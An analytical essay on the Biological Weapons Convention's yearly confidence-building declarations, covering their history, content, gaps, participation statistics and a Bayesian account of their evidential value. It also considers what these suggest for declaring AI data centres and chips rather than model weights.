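# Facility declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention and what they suggest for AI

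## The treaty, its yearly forms, and the AI terms used here

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, and more than 180 states now belong to it. The treaty has no inspection system. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other information every year on their most secure laboratories, and they later added information on research on defence against biological attack, vaccine plants and a few related matters. The forms they use are called confidence-building measures, or CBMs.

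The forms on laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants are capacity declarations, in which a state reports its facilities, staff and programmes. In a stock declaration, a state would report how many weapons or how much material it holds. The BWC's members exchange no such figures, and a laboratory can in any case regrow a pathogen from a trace. Governments that want agreements on artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A finished AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. The buildings where companies make and run the largest models, however, are big and stay where they are. The record of the biological declarations is therefore evidence, though only indirect, of what declarations of AI data centres might achieve.

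### What Article I bans

Under Article I, members undertake not to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. This wording comes from the account of the treaty by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation). The article does not list forbidden organisms. It also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery.

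The same flask of anthrax bacteria can thus be lawful or unlawful, depending on why it is held. A vaccine developer, for example, has a good reason to hold some. An outsider could in principle measure the amount, but would have to infer the purpose from who pays for the work, who does it, what they publish, and whether the equipment fits the stated aim.

Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, had advised the US government during the treaty negotiations, and he described this difficulty to Soviet scientists in Moscow in October 1986. According to the meeting record of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences (1986), he thought definition might be a graver problem than verification, which means checking whether a state complies without relying on its word alone. He said the treaty was somewhat vague about what level of production would clearly mark an effort as offensive. He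 also said that forbidden production needed only fairly small facilities, close in scale to those for permitted research, and that defensive work, such as making vaccines or testing likely threat agents to improve countermeasures, was hard to separate from work with offensive goals. Biology is dual use in this sense, because the same tools, training and knowledge serve permitted and prohibited ends.

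Members have few ways of settling such questions. They can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, but NTI points out that no organisation exists to implement the treaty. Negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sorts the existing mechanisms into legally binding, politically binding and wholly voluntary layers, and describes a further layer, verification, as elusive. The Implementation Support Unit, a small office that the members created in 2006 inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), is the nearest thing to a secretariat. It collects the yearly forms and passes them on, but has no mandate to analyse them.

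### How the forms came about

Members of the BWC meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the second of these conferences, in September 1986, produced the CBMs. Their stated aim was "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and a further purpose was to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. People on both sides of the Cold War supported listing dangerous facilities. At the Moscow meeting a few weeks later, a Soviet foreign ministry official described his government's offers to declare hazardous facilities and the basic thrust of their research, and said he was surprised that the United States had rejected legally binding verification measures. Lederberg called registering high-hazard facilities a useful step.

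According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the conference agreed on four measures: data on high-safety laboratories (A), reports of unusual outbreaks (B), encouragement to publish research (C) and contacts between scientists (D). Experts from 39 member states drew up the forms in the spring of 1987, for every measure except C. They set the first exchange for 15 October 1987. In each later year, returns covering the previous calendar year were due by 15 April, which is still the deadline. Funding remained unsettled because the UN secretariat ruled out using its regular budget and the members did not explicitly undertake to pay.

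In 1991 the members expanded the set to roughly its present form. They extended measure A to biological defence research, added declarations of legislation (E), past weapons and defence programmes (F) and vaccine plants (G), and introduced a cover sheet on which a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare".

Change came slowly after that. The 1996 conference did not change the forms, and the one that began in 2001 ended without a final declaration. In 2006 the members could not agree on new forms but did modernise how they were delivered. Until then UNODA had compiled the returns, untranslated and unedited, into a single printed document, typically over 1,000 pages long, and sent it to the members' diplomatic missions. From 2007 the Implementation Support Unit posted the returns on a restricted website, and it now also reminds governments of the deadline three months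 ahead. The members last changed the forms in 2011, when they dropped measure D, shortened B, and amended E and the first part of A. Pearson and Sims, in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, judged that conference's overall outcome to be modest.

States submitted ten working papers on the CBMs for the meetings of 2018 to 2020 but reached no consensus on further changes. The chair of the BWC Working Group, which works on strengthening the treaty, then proposed in the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) that members begin a review of the forms at their Tenth Review Conference and repeat it once in every five-year cycle. The group was still negotiating its report after its August 2026 session. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted five negotiating days left before the conference, which is due in 2027.

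### What states report

Form A, part 1, covers research centres with a maximum-containment laboratory, meaning one built to biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest of four levels. Such laboratories are for organisms that usually cause serious disease, pass readily between individuals and mostly lack an effective treatment or preventive measure. Ebola virus is the familiar example. On the current form, which appears in UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*, a state gives:

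- the name of the facility, and the public or private organisation responsible for it
- its location and postal address
- the sources of its funding, including whether the defence ministry pays for all or part of the activity
- the number of maximum-containment units, and the size of each in square metres
- the scope of the work in general terms, with the types of micro-organisms or toxins "as appropriate"

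The duty extends to any facility under the state's jurisdiction or control, so a laboratory abroad counts as well.

A state without a BSL-4 laboratory instead answers yes or no for BSL-3 and for BSL-2, to show the highest level at which anyone on its territory handles pathogens. It does not have to name any sites. A state that has declared a BSL-4 laboratory can skip these questions.

The members had agreed to exchange data on high-safety laboratories and on laboratories of any safety level that "specialize in permitted biological activities directly related to the Convention", but the detailed instructions include only the BSL-4 criterion. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) encourages states without a BSL-4 laboratory to describe the places where they handle their most dangerous pathogens, and suggests adding facilities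 that work on plant diseases. It makes clear that both are optional and that the strict requirement covers only laboratories at BSL-4 or its equivalent.

Part 2 of Form A, on defence research, is much more detailed. The state first declares whether it has any national programme of research and development on defence against biological attack. If it does, it describes the programme's objectives, gives the total funding and its sources, states what proportion goes to contractors and other non-defence facilities, and attaches a diagram of who reports to whom. It then completes a separate sheet for each facility that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the programme. The sheet covers laboratory floor area at levels 2, 3 and 4; staff, divided into military and civilian and also into scientists, engineers, technicians and support; the scientific disciplines present; and spending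 on research, development, and test and evaluation. The state also lists papers published by the facility in the past twelve months and describes the facility's work, including the types of organism studied and any outdoor experiments with biological aerosols.

Outsiders can use figures of this kind to find things to question, such as a sudden rise in staff without a matching rise in publications, or a large level 3 area at a site with a modest stated purpose. Much still depends on the reporting government's judgement, because the form gives no threshold for a "substantial proportion". A 2018 working paper also recommended stating more clearly that civilian defence programmes count as well as military ones.

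States declare vaccine plants on Form G. These plants matter because many grow micro-organisms in bulk, using equipment that has other uses. Yet the form is the shortest of the facility declarations, with three fields: the plant's name, its mailing address and a general description of the diseases its vaccines cover. States do not report production volume, vessel capacity or staff numbers.

The remaining measures, B, C, E and F, do not cover current facilities. Form B is for outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern, and its fields include the suspected source, the symptoms, and the numbers of cases and deaths. Members recognised in 2011 that there is no universal standard for what counts as a departure. A link to a national or international website with outbreak data may now satisfy the requirement. Under measure C, which has no form, states describe their policy on publishing biological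 research. The underlying recommendation is that basic research should generally be unclassified.

Form E is a yes-or-no grid on which a state indicates whether it has laws, regulations or other measures against biological weapons, on the export and import of dangerous micro-organisms, and on laboratory safety and security, and whether it has amended any of them in the past year. On Form F, the state declares past offensive and defensive programmes since 1 January 1946, giving the period of activity and a summary of each. This is the only form on which a government is supposed to disclose a weapons programme. The summary of an offensive programme should indicate whether the work included production, testing, weaponisation, stockpiling and the destruction of what was made.

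Each government can also choose to publish its return or restrict it to other members, according to *Confidence Building Measures*, UNODA's short public account of the system.

### What the forms leave out

Whether Article I prohibits holding an agent depends on its type, quantity and purpose, but no form has a field for quantity. States name types of micro-organism in both parts of Form A and may mention old stockpiles on Form F. Other governments could therefore learn something about the types of organism at the declared sites from a complete set of forms, but not the quantities, and they would have to judge purpose from funding, staffing and publications.

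The forms also omit most laboratories. A university, hospital or company laboratory that works at level 3 appears on a form only if it has a substantial part in a national defence programme. This leaves a wide gap, because laboratories ordinarily handle the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and tularaemia at level 3 or below, and past weapons programmes took an interest in all three. The BSL-4 criterion selects the organisms most dangerous to laboratory workers, which are not necessarily those that would make the best weapons.

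Form G leaves out factories that make vaccines for animals, although these also grow pathogens in quantity. A 2020 working paper proposed adding them. Two others, from 2017 and 2019, addressed a less obvious gap. A state declares only factories whose human vaccines it has itself licensed, so a factory that produces solely under a foreign licence may go undeclared. The system does not cover general industrial fermentation, such as the production of enzymes or antibiotics, at all. Lederberg had already told his Soviet hosts in 1986 that industrial biotechnology was greatly expanding investment in large microbiological facilities, which might be able to produce weapons agents.

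### The dispute over "politically binding"

The treaty does not mention the forms. Their authority comes from the 1986 conference, which decided by consensus that members "are to implement, on the basis of mutual co-operation", the measures it listed. Such commitments are usually called "politically binding", and *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, a briefing by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, uses that term for the CBMs. Governments have promised each other to file the forms, but one that files nothing does not thereby break the treaty.

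Members disagree about how much the label commits them to. The UN offices take the stricter view. UNODA concluded in its guide that all members are required to participate, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit wrote that each of them is to provide a return "each and every year", if only to confirm that it has nothing to declare. Other participants hold that the returns are completely voluntary. When the working group discussed this in August 2025, delegations mostly restated these positions, according to CBW Events, which publishes daily summaries of the Geneva meetings. Several speakers backed a suggestion to end the argument by making the returns mandatory.

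The chair did not adopt that suggestion in the confidence-building part of his draft two months later. He proposed training, technical help and a step-by-step approach, under which a government that has trouble with the forms would submit them piecemeal at first and work towards a complete return. Members had agreed to consider much the same approach in 2012 and 2013, with the assurance that an imperfect first return would have no negative consequences.

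The 1986 sentence supports both the view that filing is obligatory and the view that it is voluntary. "Are to implement" implies a duty, while "mutual co-operation" suggests an arrangement among willing states. Nobody can enforce either reading, so the choice matters mainly for how other governments may treat a state that doesn't file. They can fairly raise a missing return as a lapse if filing is obligatory, but it means very little if filing is voluntary. This affects many states, since participation first reached half of the membership in 2021.

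### Weights, training, compute and data centres

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, sometimes more than a trillion, called model weights. These start as random values. The developer then feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and has a program adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this process many times is called training. For the largest models, training takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips working together.

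When training ends, a model's weights are a set of files. Even a very large model's weights fit on a few ordinary storage drives, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can then keep a reliable list of who holds copies.

Running a model, or inference, means loading its trained weights onto chips and using them to turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, but a company with millions of users runs many copies at once and may need as many chips for inference as for training, or more.

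Compute is the amount of computation a developer uses or has available. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or, more loosely, as the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Most of the compute for large models is in data centres, buildings that house the chips and their power supply, cooling and network links. The same building, and often the same chips, can train a model one month and run it the next, or do work unrelated to AI.

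A data-centre declaration modelled on Form A, part 1, would give the owner, the location, the source of funds, the number of chips and a general description of the work. It would not cover weights, much as the biological forms do not cover quantities of agent. Weights are only partly comparable to a bacterial culture. Growing a trace of bacteria into enough for a weapon takes equipment and time. Copying a file of weights takes minutes or hours, but running the copy requires chips.

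## Why a count of stocks says little about things that copy themselves

Other governments would learn very little from a quantity field on the yearly biological forms. A count helps an outsider when the thing counted is slow and expensive to make, as missiles are, because the number then stays roughly right for months or years. A count of bacteria or computer files can soon be wrong, since anyone who keeps back a single one can make more.

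### Missiles and microbes

Suppose a state declares 500 missiles and its factories can build at most 50 a year. (These figures, like those in the examples below, are invented.) A year later the state has at most 550, and after two years at most 600. If it hid ten missiles from the original count, the limits become 560 and 610, so the error doesn't grow. Other governments can use such a count in their planning. They also have some chance of checking it, because building missiles takes materials, factories and time.

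If every cell in a culture divides in two at regular intervals, one cell becomes 2^n cells after n doublings, or about a thousand after 10, a million after 20 and a trillion after 40. This is an idealisation, because real cultures run out of food and space and a quantity of bacteria is not yet a weapon, but it shows how little the starting quantity matters. A state that destroyed all but a millionth of its stock could restore the whole in 20 doublings, and one that kept only a billionth would need 30.

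Going from a starting amount S to a wanted amount W takes log2(W/S) doublings. A stock declaration would report S. Cutting S to a thousandth adds only about ten doublings, and a state could start again from an undeclared amount far too small for any inspector to find.

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological arms control, considered whether the BWC could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with declarations and inspections. In *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter of Smithson, Woollett and Pearson's *Biological Weapons Proliferation* (1998), he concluded that limits on the amount of agent that a country or a single facility may hold are "not technically feasible". He also pointed out that a state could make biological agents when it wanted them instead of keeping a stockpile. A state could therefore truthfully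 declare that it held none and still have a weapons programme.

Russia has nonetheless revived the idea of counting in the current BWC talks. Its proposals include agreed lists of pathogens and equipment, and material accountancy as a way to judge compliance, according to Littlewood and Lentzos's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). Nuclear inspectors use material accountancy, recording what enters and leaves a plant, measuring what is there, and asking about any difference. Most Western members reject the method for biology, and Littlewood and Lentzos agree that it will not work, for a reason unrelated to regrowth. Whether Article I allows an agent depends on its purpose, and even a correct and lasting figure would not show if the holder meant to make a vaccine or a weapon.

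The Russian position has some basis in the treaty, since Article I mentions quantities. A very large stock of a dangerous agent would be hard to explain without a vaccine programme that needed it. But a government with such a stock would have good reason to leave it off the form, and a small declared figure would not reassure anyone who understood that a small culture can be grown into a large one.

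### Counting vials in the laboratory

American laboratories have faced this problem under the US Select Agent Program, which requires them to register before holding any listed pathogen or toxin. The list had more than 80 entries in 2009. Laboratories must keep an up-to-date inventory with matching labels, and retain their records for three years. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) examined whether counting these materials made anyone safer.

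The committee thought it useful to know which agents a laboratory holds and where, but saw little value in measuring how much, except when material enters or leaves the laboratory. A thief could take an undetectable amount from one vial and grow a new culture from it, leaving the vial count unchanged. Unlike plutonium, micro-organisms can also disappear without leaving a danger behind, because staff can kill them completely with heat. The committee concluded that relying on vial counts creates a false sense of security and is counter-productive.

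The committee recommended that laboratories record the identity of each agent, its location, who has access and when, and what the holder intends to do with it. The records should cover cultures in use as well as those in storage. But the committee kept the requirement to record amounts for toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Like missiles, toxins cannot reproduce. The committee therefore dropped the count only for material that can regrow, as the argument about doubling would predict.

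In the same chapter, the committee also advised concentrating scrutiny on the most dangerous agents and on facilities with equipment that could turn them into weapons. This advice supports looking at capacity but only partly applies to a treaty between states. The National Research Council was considering a laboratory whose managers want to catch a dishonest employee. Under the BWC, the suspect would be the government itself, which would write its own access records.

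Five years later, a discovery showed that an inventory can also be wrong when nobody is hiding anything. On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before his laboratory moved. At the back he found twelve cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They held 327 sealed glass vials, six of them labeled as forms of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced the find a week later. Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* reported that the material contained smallpox DNA, though it was not yet clear whether the virus could still grow.

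The FDA's review (2016) could not establish who had made the vials or how they reached the cold room. The labels suggested dates between about 1946 and 1964, before the building went up in 1968. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, it recommended that only two institutions keep the virus, the CDC in the United States and a Russian state research centre. The FDA did not fully inventory its laboratories then or in 2003, when the Select Agent Program took effect. No single person was responsible for the cold room. The CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

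For 34 years, then, an American declaration of smallpox stocks would have left out the Bethesda vials, and the people who wrote it would have believed it was accurate. The FDA responded by searching all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing, and by making one person responsible for each. These measures are largely consistent with the committee's advice, since they establish what is present, where it is and who looks after it. But they also required a deliberate search by an owner with full access to the premises, and foreign governments reading a declaration form would have no such access and could not carry out such a search.

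### Weights and the chips that run them

A count of model files has the same weakness as a count of vials. A developer that declares three copies of a model's weights could soon have three thousand. If everyone who holds the file copies it once per round, one file becomes about a million after 20 rounds, just as with the bacteria. Deletion is also hard to verify, because a developer can show an inspector that a particular drive is blank but not that no other drive has the file.

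Each copy, however, occupies chips for as long as it runs. Suppose a state has 100,000 suitable chips and a model that needs 8 of them per copy. It can run 100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 copies at once, and it needs only one file to do so, because the operator can load the same file onto each group of eight chips. Having a million files would not let the state run more copies, because the number of chips sets the limit.

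A chip count is also like a missile count in that errors do not grow on their own. If the state had hidden another 20,000 chips, it could run 15,000 copies, a fifth more than outsiders believed. That might matter a good deal, but the state would have to make or buy any further chips. This is the main reason to expect more from a declaration of data centres than from a declaration of files, and in this respect declarations suit AI better than biology.

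The comparison with missiles holds only while the other figures in the example stay fixed. If engineers found a way to run the same model on four chips instead of eight, the same hardware would run 25,000 copies, but the declaration would stay the same. A smaller model with equal abilities would have a similar effect. If one copy were enough to do the harm that other governments fear, the state would need only eight chips, which it could hide far more easily than a data centre. How much reassurance governments can take from a chip count therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous capability needs, which has to be measured.

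Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were being used for. The 12,500 copies might be answering customers' questions or looking for weaknesses in another country's power grid. If a customer had rented the chips to run stolen weights, the owner might not know either. Counting chips solves the problem of regrowth, but it does not establish purpose, which is what Article I's ban on biological weapons depends on.

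### How much a clean form should change anyone's mind

A capacity declaration is still a statement by the party under suspicion. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far such a statement should alter an outsider's estimate that a state is cheating:

P(cheat | clean form) = P(clean form | cheat) × P(cheat) ÷ P(clean form)

The vertical bar means "given". P(cheat) is the prior, the estimate before the form arrives, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the estimate afterwards. P(clean form) is the chance of seeing a clean form from any state, whether cheating or honest. A clean form is complete and contains nothing that conflicts with what others know.

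Suppose the prior probability that a state is cheating is 10%. Suppose also that honest states file a clean form 90% of the time, since some miss the deadline or make mistakes, and that cheating states file one 80% of the time. After a state files a clean form, the probability that it is cheating is (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 9.0%. The form lowers the estimate by about one percentage point.

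Suppose outsiders then visit sites in the states that filed clean forms, and that they catch half of the cheats and clear every honest state. The estimated chance that a state passing both tests is cheating falls to about 4.7%. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary states, 100 of which cheat.

| | Cheats | Honest states | Share that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any form | 100 | 900 | 10% |
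| Clean form | 80 | 810 | 9.0% |
| Clean form, and a visit finds nothing | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Missing or faulty form | 20 | 90 | 18.2% |

A clean form is reassuring only if cheats find it harder to file than honest states do. Here it barely changes the estimated probability of cheating, because cheats file one 80% of the time and honest states 90%. If the two rates were equal, a clean form wouldn't change the estimate at all, however long and detailed it was. If cheats managed it only 20% of the time, a clean form would lower the estimate to 2.4%.

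States in the last row of the table, those with a missing or faulty form, are almost twice as likely as average to be cheating, yet more than four in five of them are honest. Training and technical help, which the chair of the BWC working group proposed in 2025, would mainly affect these honest states. If every honest state filed a clean form, the chance that a state with a clean form is cheating would fall only slightly, from 9.0% to 8.2%. But the 90 honest states would then leave the last row, so only cheats would have missing or faulty forms. In practice some honest errors would remain, as the Bethesda boxes suggest. Still, the best argument for getting every state to file may be that it makes missing or faulty forms easier to interpret.

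States file every year, but later clean forms add little to the evidence from the first. A government that has found a way to describe a secret laboratory as a vaccine institute can use the same description again the next year. Ten clean forms in a row would lower the estimate from 10% to about 3.3% only if each year's form were an independent test.

A long series of forms may also help inspectors decide where to go. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, described a plan, under discussion at the time, for mandatory declarations that would build up a picture of each country's normal pattern of activity. A change in the pattern could then justify a visit, so the forms would not have to establish on their own whether a state was honest.

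### Making a form harder for a cheat

The early biological returns were very easy to falsify. Leitenberg noted that many of those filed between 1987 and 1992 were a single line stating compliance. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while it ran a secret weapons programme. Details of floor area, staff, funding and publications are harder to falsify because they have to agree with one another and with whatever other governments learn from satellites, scientific journals or defectors. Where those outside sources are poor, a cheat can invent a consistent set of answers, and the extra questions mostly take up honest states' time.

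A state can also cheat without writing anything false. In 1986 the biologist Raymond Zilinskas thought that confirming the absence of weapons work in a country's BSL-4 laboratories was probably the best single sign of its innocence. Leitenberg pointed out that Iraq, which did have a weapons programme, appeared to have no such laboratory. A state in that position could truthfully declare none. Declarations can therefore distinguish cheats from honest states only if they cover something the cheats need. Tucker advised combining several criteria for which facilities to declare, since none was sufficient alone.

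Site access makes false declarations riskier, even for cheats whom no inspector ever visits. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, worked out the reasoning in 1998, and Rosenberg, in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, presented it to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2001. If outsiders have no access, a government that wants to make weapons will prefer to do so inside a legitimate, declared facility, where equipment and staff have an innocent explanation. Random visits make that risky. The government can move the work to an undeclared site, but then it has no cover story, must hide everything it should have declared, and commits a violation merely by having the site. Tucker described the same dilemma and concluded that declarations, routine visits and challenge inspections would be stronger together than the sum of their parts.

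Suppose, using invented numbers, that without visits a cheat runs a 2% risk of exposure at a declared site and a 20% risk at an undeclared one, so it chooses the declared site. If random visits raise the risk there to 30%, the cheat moves to an undeclared site. Its risk has risen tenfold, even though inspectors may visit declared sites for years and find nothing wrong. That increase depends entirely on the 20% chance that someone notices a hidden site and can demand to see it. If that chance were also 2%, the cheat would move and face the same risk as before, so the visits would achieve nothing.

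The same argument applies to data centres. A state could hide a forbidden project among the ordinary commercial work in a declared centre, and visits would give it a reason to build another in secret. The value of declarations and visits would then depend largely on how well outsiders could spot an undeclared data centre.

### Whether a weak check is worse than none

BWC members argued over much the same issue when they met in 1991. Most wanted to add verification measures even if those would not be completely effective. The United States objected that nobody had found a way to verify the treaty. Leitenberg quotes the head of the US delegation, who summed up the two positions as "some verification was better than none" and "bad verification was worse than none".

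By Bayes' rule, the majority had the stronger argument as long as governments know how weak the evidence is. A clean form that lowers the estimated chance of cheating from 10% to 9.0% does no harm if readers lower their estimate by that much. The American worry makes sense if readers overrate the form. Someone who believes that only 20% of cheats can produce a clean form will estimate 2.4% when the correct figure is 9.0%, and may relax other precautions. The National Research Council committee had the same worry about vial counts.

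The United States also distinguished confidence-building from verification. Edward Lacey, a US ambassador to the later BWC conferences, explained in 1992 that confidence-building gives participants information and lets them show that their activities are no threat. Verification, he said, should also deter violations and detect them in time to respond. By the first standard, the yearly forms can succeed without catching any violators. But the more easily a dishonest state could file the same form, the less the form helps an honest state show that it is harmless, so the two purposes are harder to separate than Lacey's distinction implies.

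The United States came to favour verification in 1993 but turned against it again in July 2001, when it rejected the draft inspection protocol. In a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), it said the draft would not enhance confidence in compliance, would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons, and would put security and business secrets at risk. Rosenberg had answered the first point in her testimony a few weeks earlier. She accepted that no inspection system could detect violations with high confidence, but said the negotiators had never aimed for that. They wanted to make cheating risky enough to deter it.

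Her reply is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how effective the visits would have been. Rosenberg listed the draft's weaknesses and attributed most of them to earlier American demands. The host government would have had at least two weeks' notice of a visit and would have controlled what inspectors did during it, so the assumption that access exposes half of the cheats may be too optimistic. If it exposed one in five, 64 cheats would remain beside the 810 honest states in the table, and the estimate would be 7.3%.

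## Submission statistics, content checks and interviews with users

The worked examples used invented rates of honest and dishonest filing. Nobody can measure the real rates without knowing which states are cheating, but there is evidence on easier questions. The UN keeps good records of how many states file, a few people have checked the returns for completeness and consistency, and researchers have interviewed officials who prepare and use them.

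### How many states file

Only 17 states took part in the first exchange, in 1987. These totals come from the official history by the BWC Implementation Support Unit:

| Period | Returns in each year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 |
| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 |
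| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |

Growth stalled for a decade in the middle of this period. States filed 52 returns in 1996 and did not exceed that number until 2006. In 2003, two years after the negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed, only 35 states filed. In 2021, 92 of the 183 member states filed, the first time that more than half had done so.

CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, a record at the time. On 14 August 2025 Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told members that 102 returns had arrived so far that year, 14 more than at the same point in 2024, and that he expected 2025 to set another record. The treaty had 189 members by then, so 54% had filed. Feakes's briefing is in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

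Published counts for the same year often differ slightly. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024), by a research group at Johns Hopkins University, gives 104 returns for 2023, where the official table has 106. A 2006 European Union study gave 46 for 2005, where the table now has 52. Late filing probably explains most of these gaps. Only 67 returns met the April deadline in 2025 (up from 39 in 2020), and UNODA's *How to submit* tells governments that a late return is much better than none. A count taken in August, or even the following January, can therefore be too low. The figures for 1987, the first year, are harder to reconcile. Ralf Trapp, a specialist who had worked at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, put the total at 30, while the official figure is 17.

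Feakes attributed the recent rise largely to outreach, and also to greater interest among members. Since 2022 his unit had run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, and nine states filed for the first time in 2025. Voluntary contributions paid for most of this work, and he warned that the gains could be lost if donors stopped giving. On this account, the extra returns come mainly from governments that have learned how to fill in the forms, rather than from a greater willingness to disclose sensitive work.

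The totals also count every return equally, whether the government ticks a few boxes on the cover sheet and attaches nothing or describes every facility in a large defence programme.

### Which states file

According to the support unit's table, nine states filed every year from 1987 to 2021: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia's record includes the Soviet declarations from the years of the secret weapons programme, so a state can file every year and still commit a very serious violation.

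Some states have filed only once or never. The European Union's *Enhancement of the Confidence-Building Measure (CBM) Process* (2006), which France submitted to that year's review conference, broke down the returns of 2000 to 2005 by the regional groups that members form at meetings. Each year, between 50% and 75% of the 32 states in the Western group filed, as did between 50% and 63% of the 24 in the Eastern group. No more than 9% of the 98 non-aligned and other states filed in any year, and 82 of them filed nothing in all six years. But 27 of those 82 had filed at least once in the 1980s or 1990s. The EU suggested that these states might think one return was enough if they had nothing more to report.

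Governments that rarely or never file have seldom explained why, and Feakes said that his unit had received little information from them. Officials who do handle the forms told the unit that they often lacked staff, time and the legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Bhutan's delegate said that small states mostly lacked technical capacity, not political will. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's online debate among specialists, *What reporting requirements do we need for the BWC?* (2011), two contributors writing about sub-Saharan Africa said that officials there saw little relevance in the forms when their countries were struggling to provide food, health care and schools.

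If filing depends so much on administrative resources, a missing return is very weak evidence of guilt. The earlier example used invented rates, with 10% of states cheating and 80% of cheats filing. If 60% of all states file, which is about the 2024 level, then only about 58% of honest states do. The chance that a state is cheating would be 13.3% if it filed and 5% if it did not, so filing would count slightly against it. The same thing can happen with real states whenever the governments able to run a weapons programme are also the ones with enough officials to prepare the returns. A missing return is more informative when similar states all file.

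In the 2011 debate, the Hamburg Research Group for Biological Arms Control proposed matching each country's reporting duties to its risk. A country without any biotechnology would file only a basic statement every five years, covering its treaty status, past weapons activities and national ban on biological weapons. Its duties would grow as it developed a life-science sector. This would remove many missing returns that cause no concern. But somebody would have to decide when a country had enough biotechnology to file in full, and a government with something to hide would have a reason to understate how much it had.

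### How many returns the public can see

Most governments let only other member states see their returns. Trapp noted that only 14 of the 71 states that filed in 2010 had put their returns on the open website. Between 2017 and 2021 the public share was 35–40% a year. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which 31 were public. Those 31 made up about 30% of the returns and came from about a sixth of the membership. Feakes put the public share at 35% in August 2025. UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026) lists the states that have filed in the current year and links to the public returns.

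Independent researchers can read only the returns that governments choose to make public, and the governments that choose openness are unlikely to be those that cause the most concern. But a government that restricts its returns does not necessarily have something to hide. Several people whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought that some governments had chosen the restricted setting years ago and never reviewed it, and that some might not know their returns were restricted.

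### What readers found in the returns

The European Union study counted returns and also examined how states had filled them in between 2000 and 2005. Most states completed the forms substantively. Many of the problems with the other states' forms came from the two boxes on the cover sheet, "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare".

Some states ticked "nothing new" and sent the previous year's information again, while others ticked it and left the form blank. Some ticked "nothing to declare" and then declared something, perhaps because they considered it insignificant. A few ticked both boxes for the same item. Others left most of a form blank without ticking either box, and some returned only the cover sheet. A reader could not tell whether the many "nothing to declare" ticks meant that states had nothing to report or that they were unwilling to report what they had. "Nothing new"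 was supposed to refer the reader to an earlier return, but states did not have to give the year, so finding the information was slow.

The EU proposed replacing the two boxes with four answers for each form. A state would say whether it was declaring something for the first time, updating an earlier declaration, reporting no change since a stated year, or reporting that it had never had anything to declare. The boxes remain, and in 2022 the support unit reported that states still completed the cover sheet in different ways, which made it hard to compile accurate statistics. Feakes raised the problem again in 2025. Members have left a known defect uncorrected for almost twenty years, although correcting it would not require any government to reveal more about its laboratories.

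The EU compared the forms only with one another, so it could find blanks, contradictions and unexplained changes, but not a laboratory that a government had left out of every return. Such irregularities are not a reliable sign of cheating, since an overworked official in an honest government may tick the wrong box.

Other specialists had reached similar conclusions about the whole system. Shearer and colleagues cite Chevrier (1998) and Hunger and Dingli (2011) for the view that low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access have limited the forms' value from the beginning.

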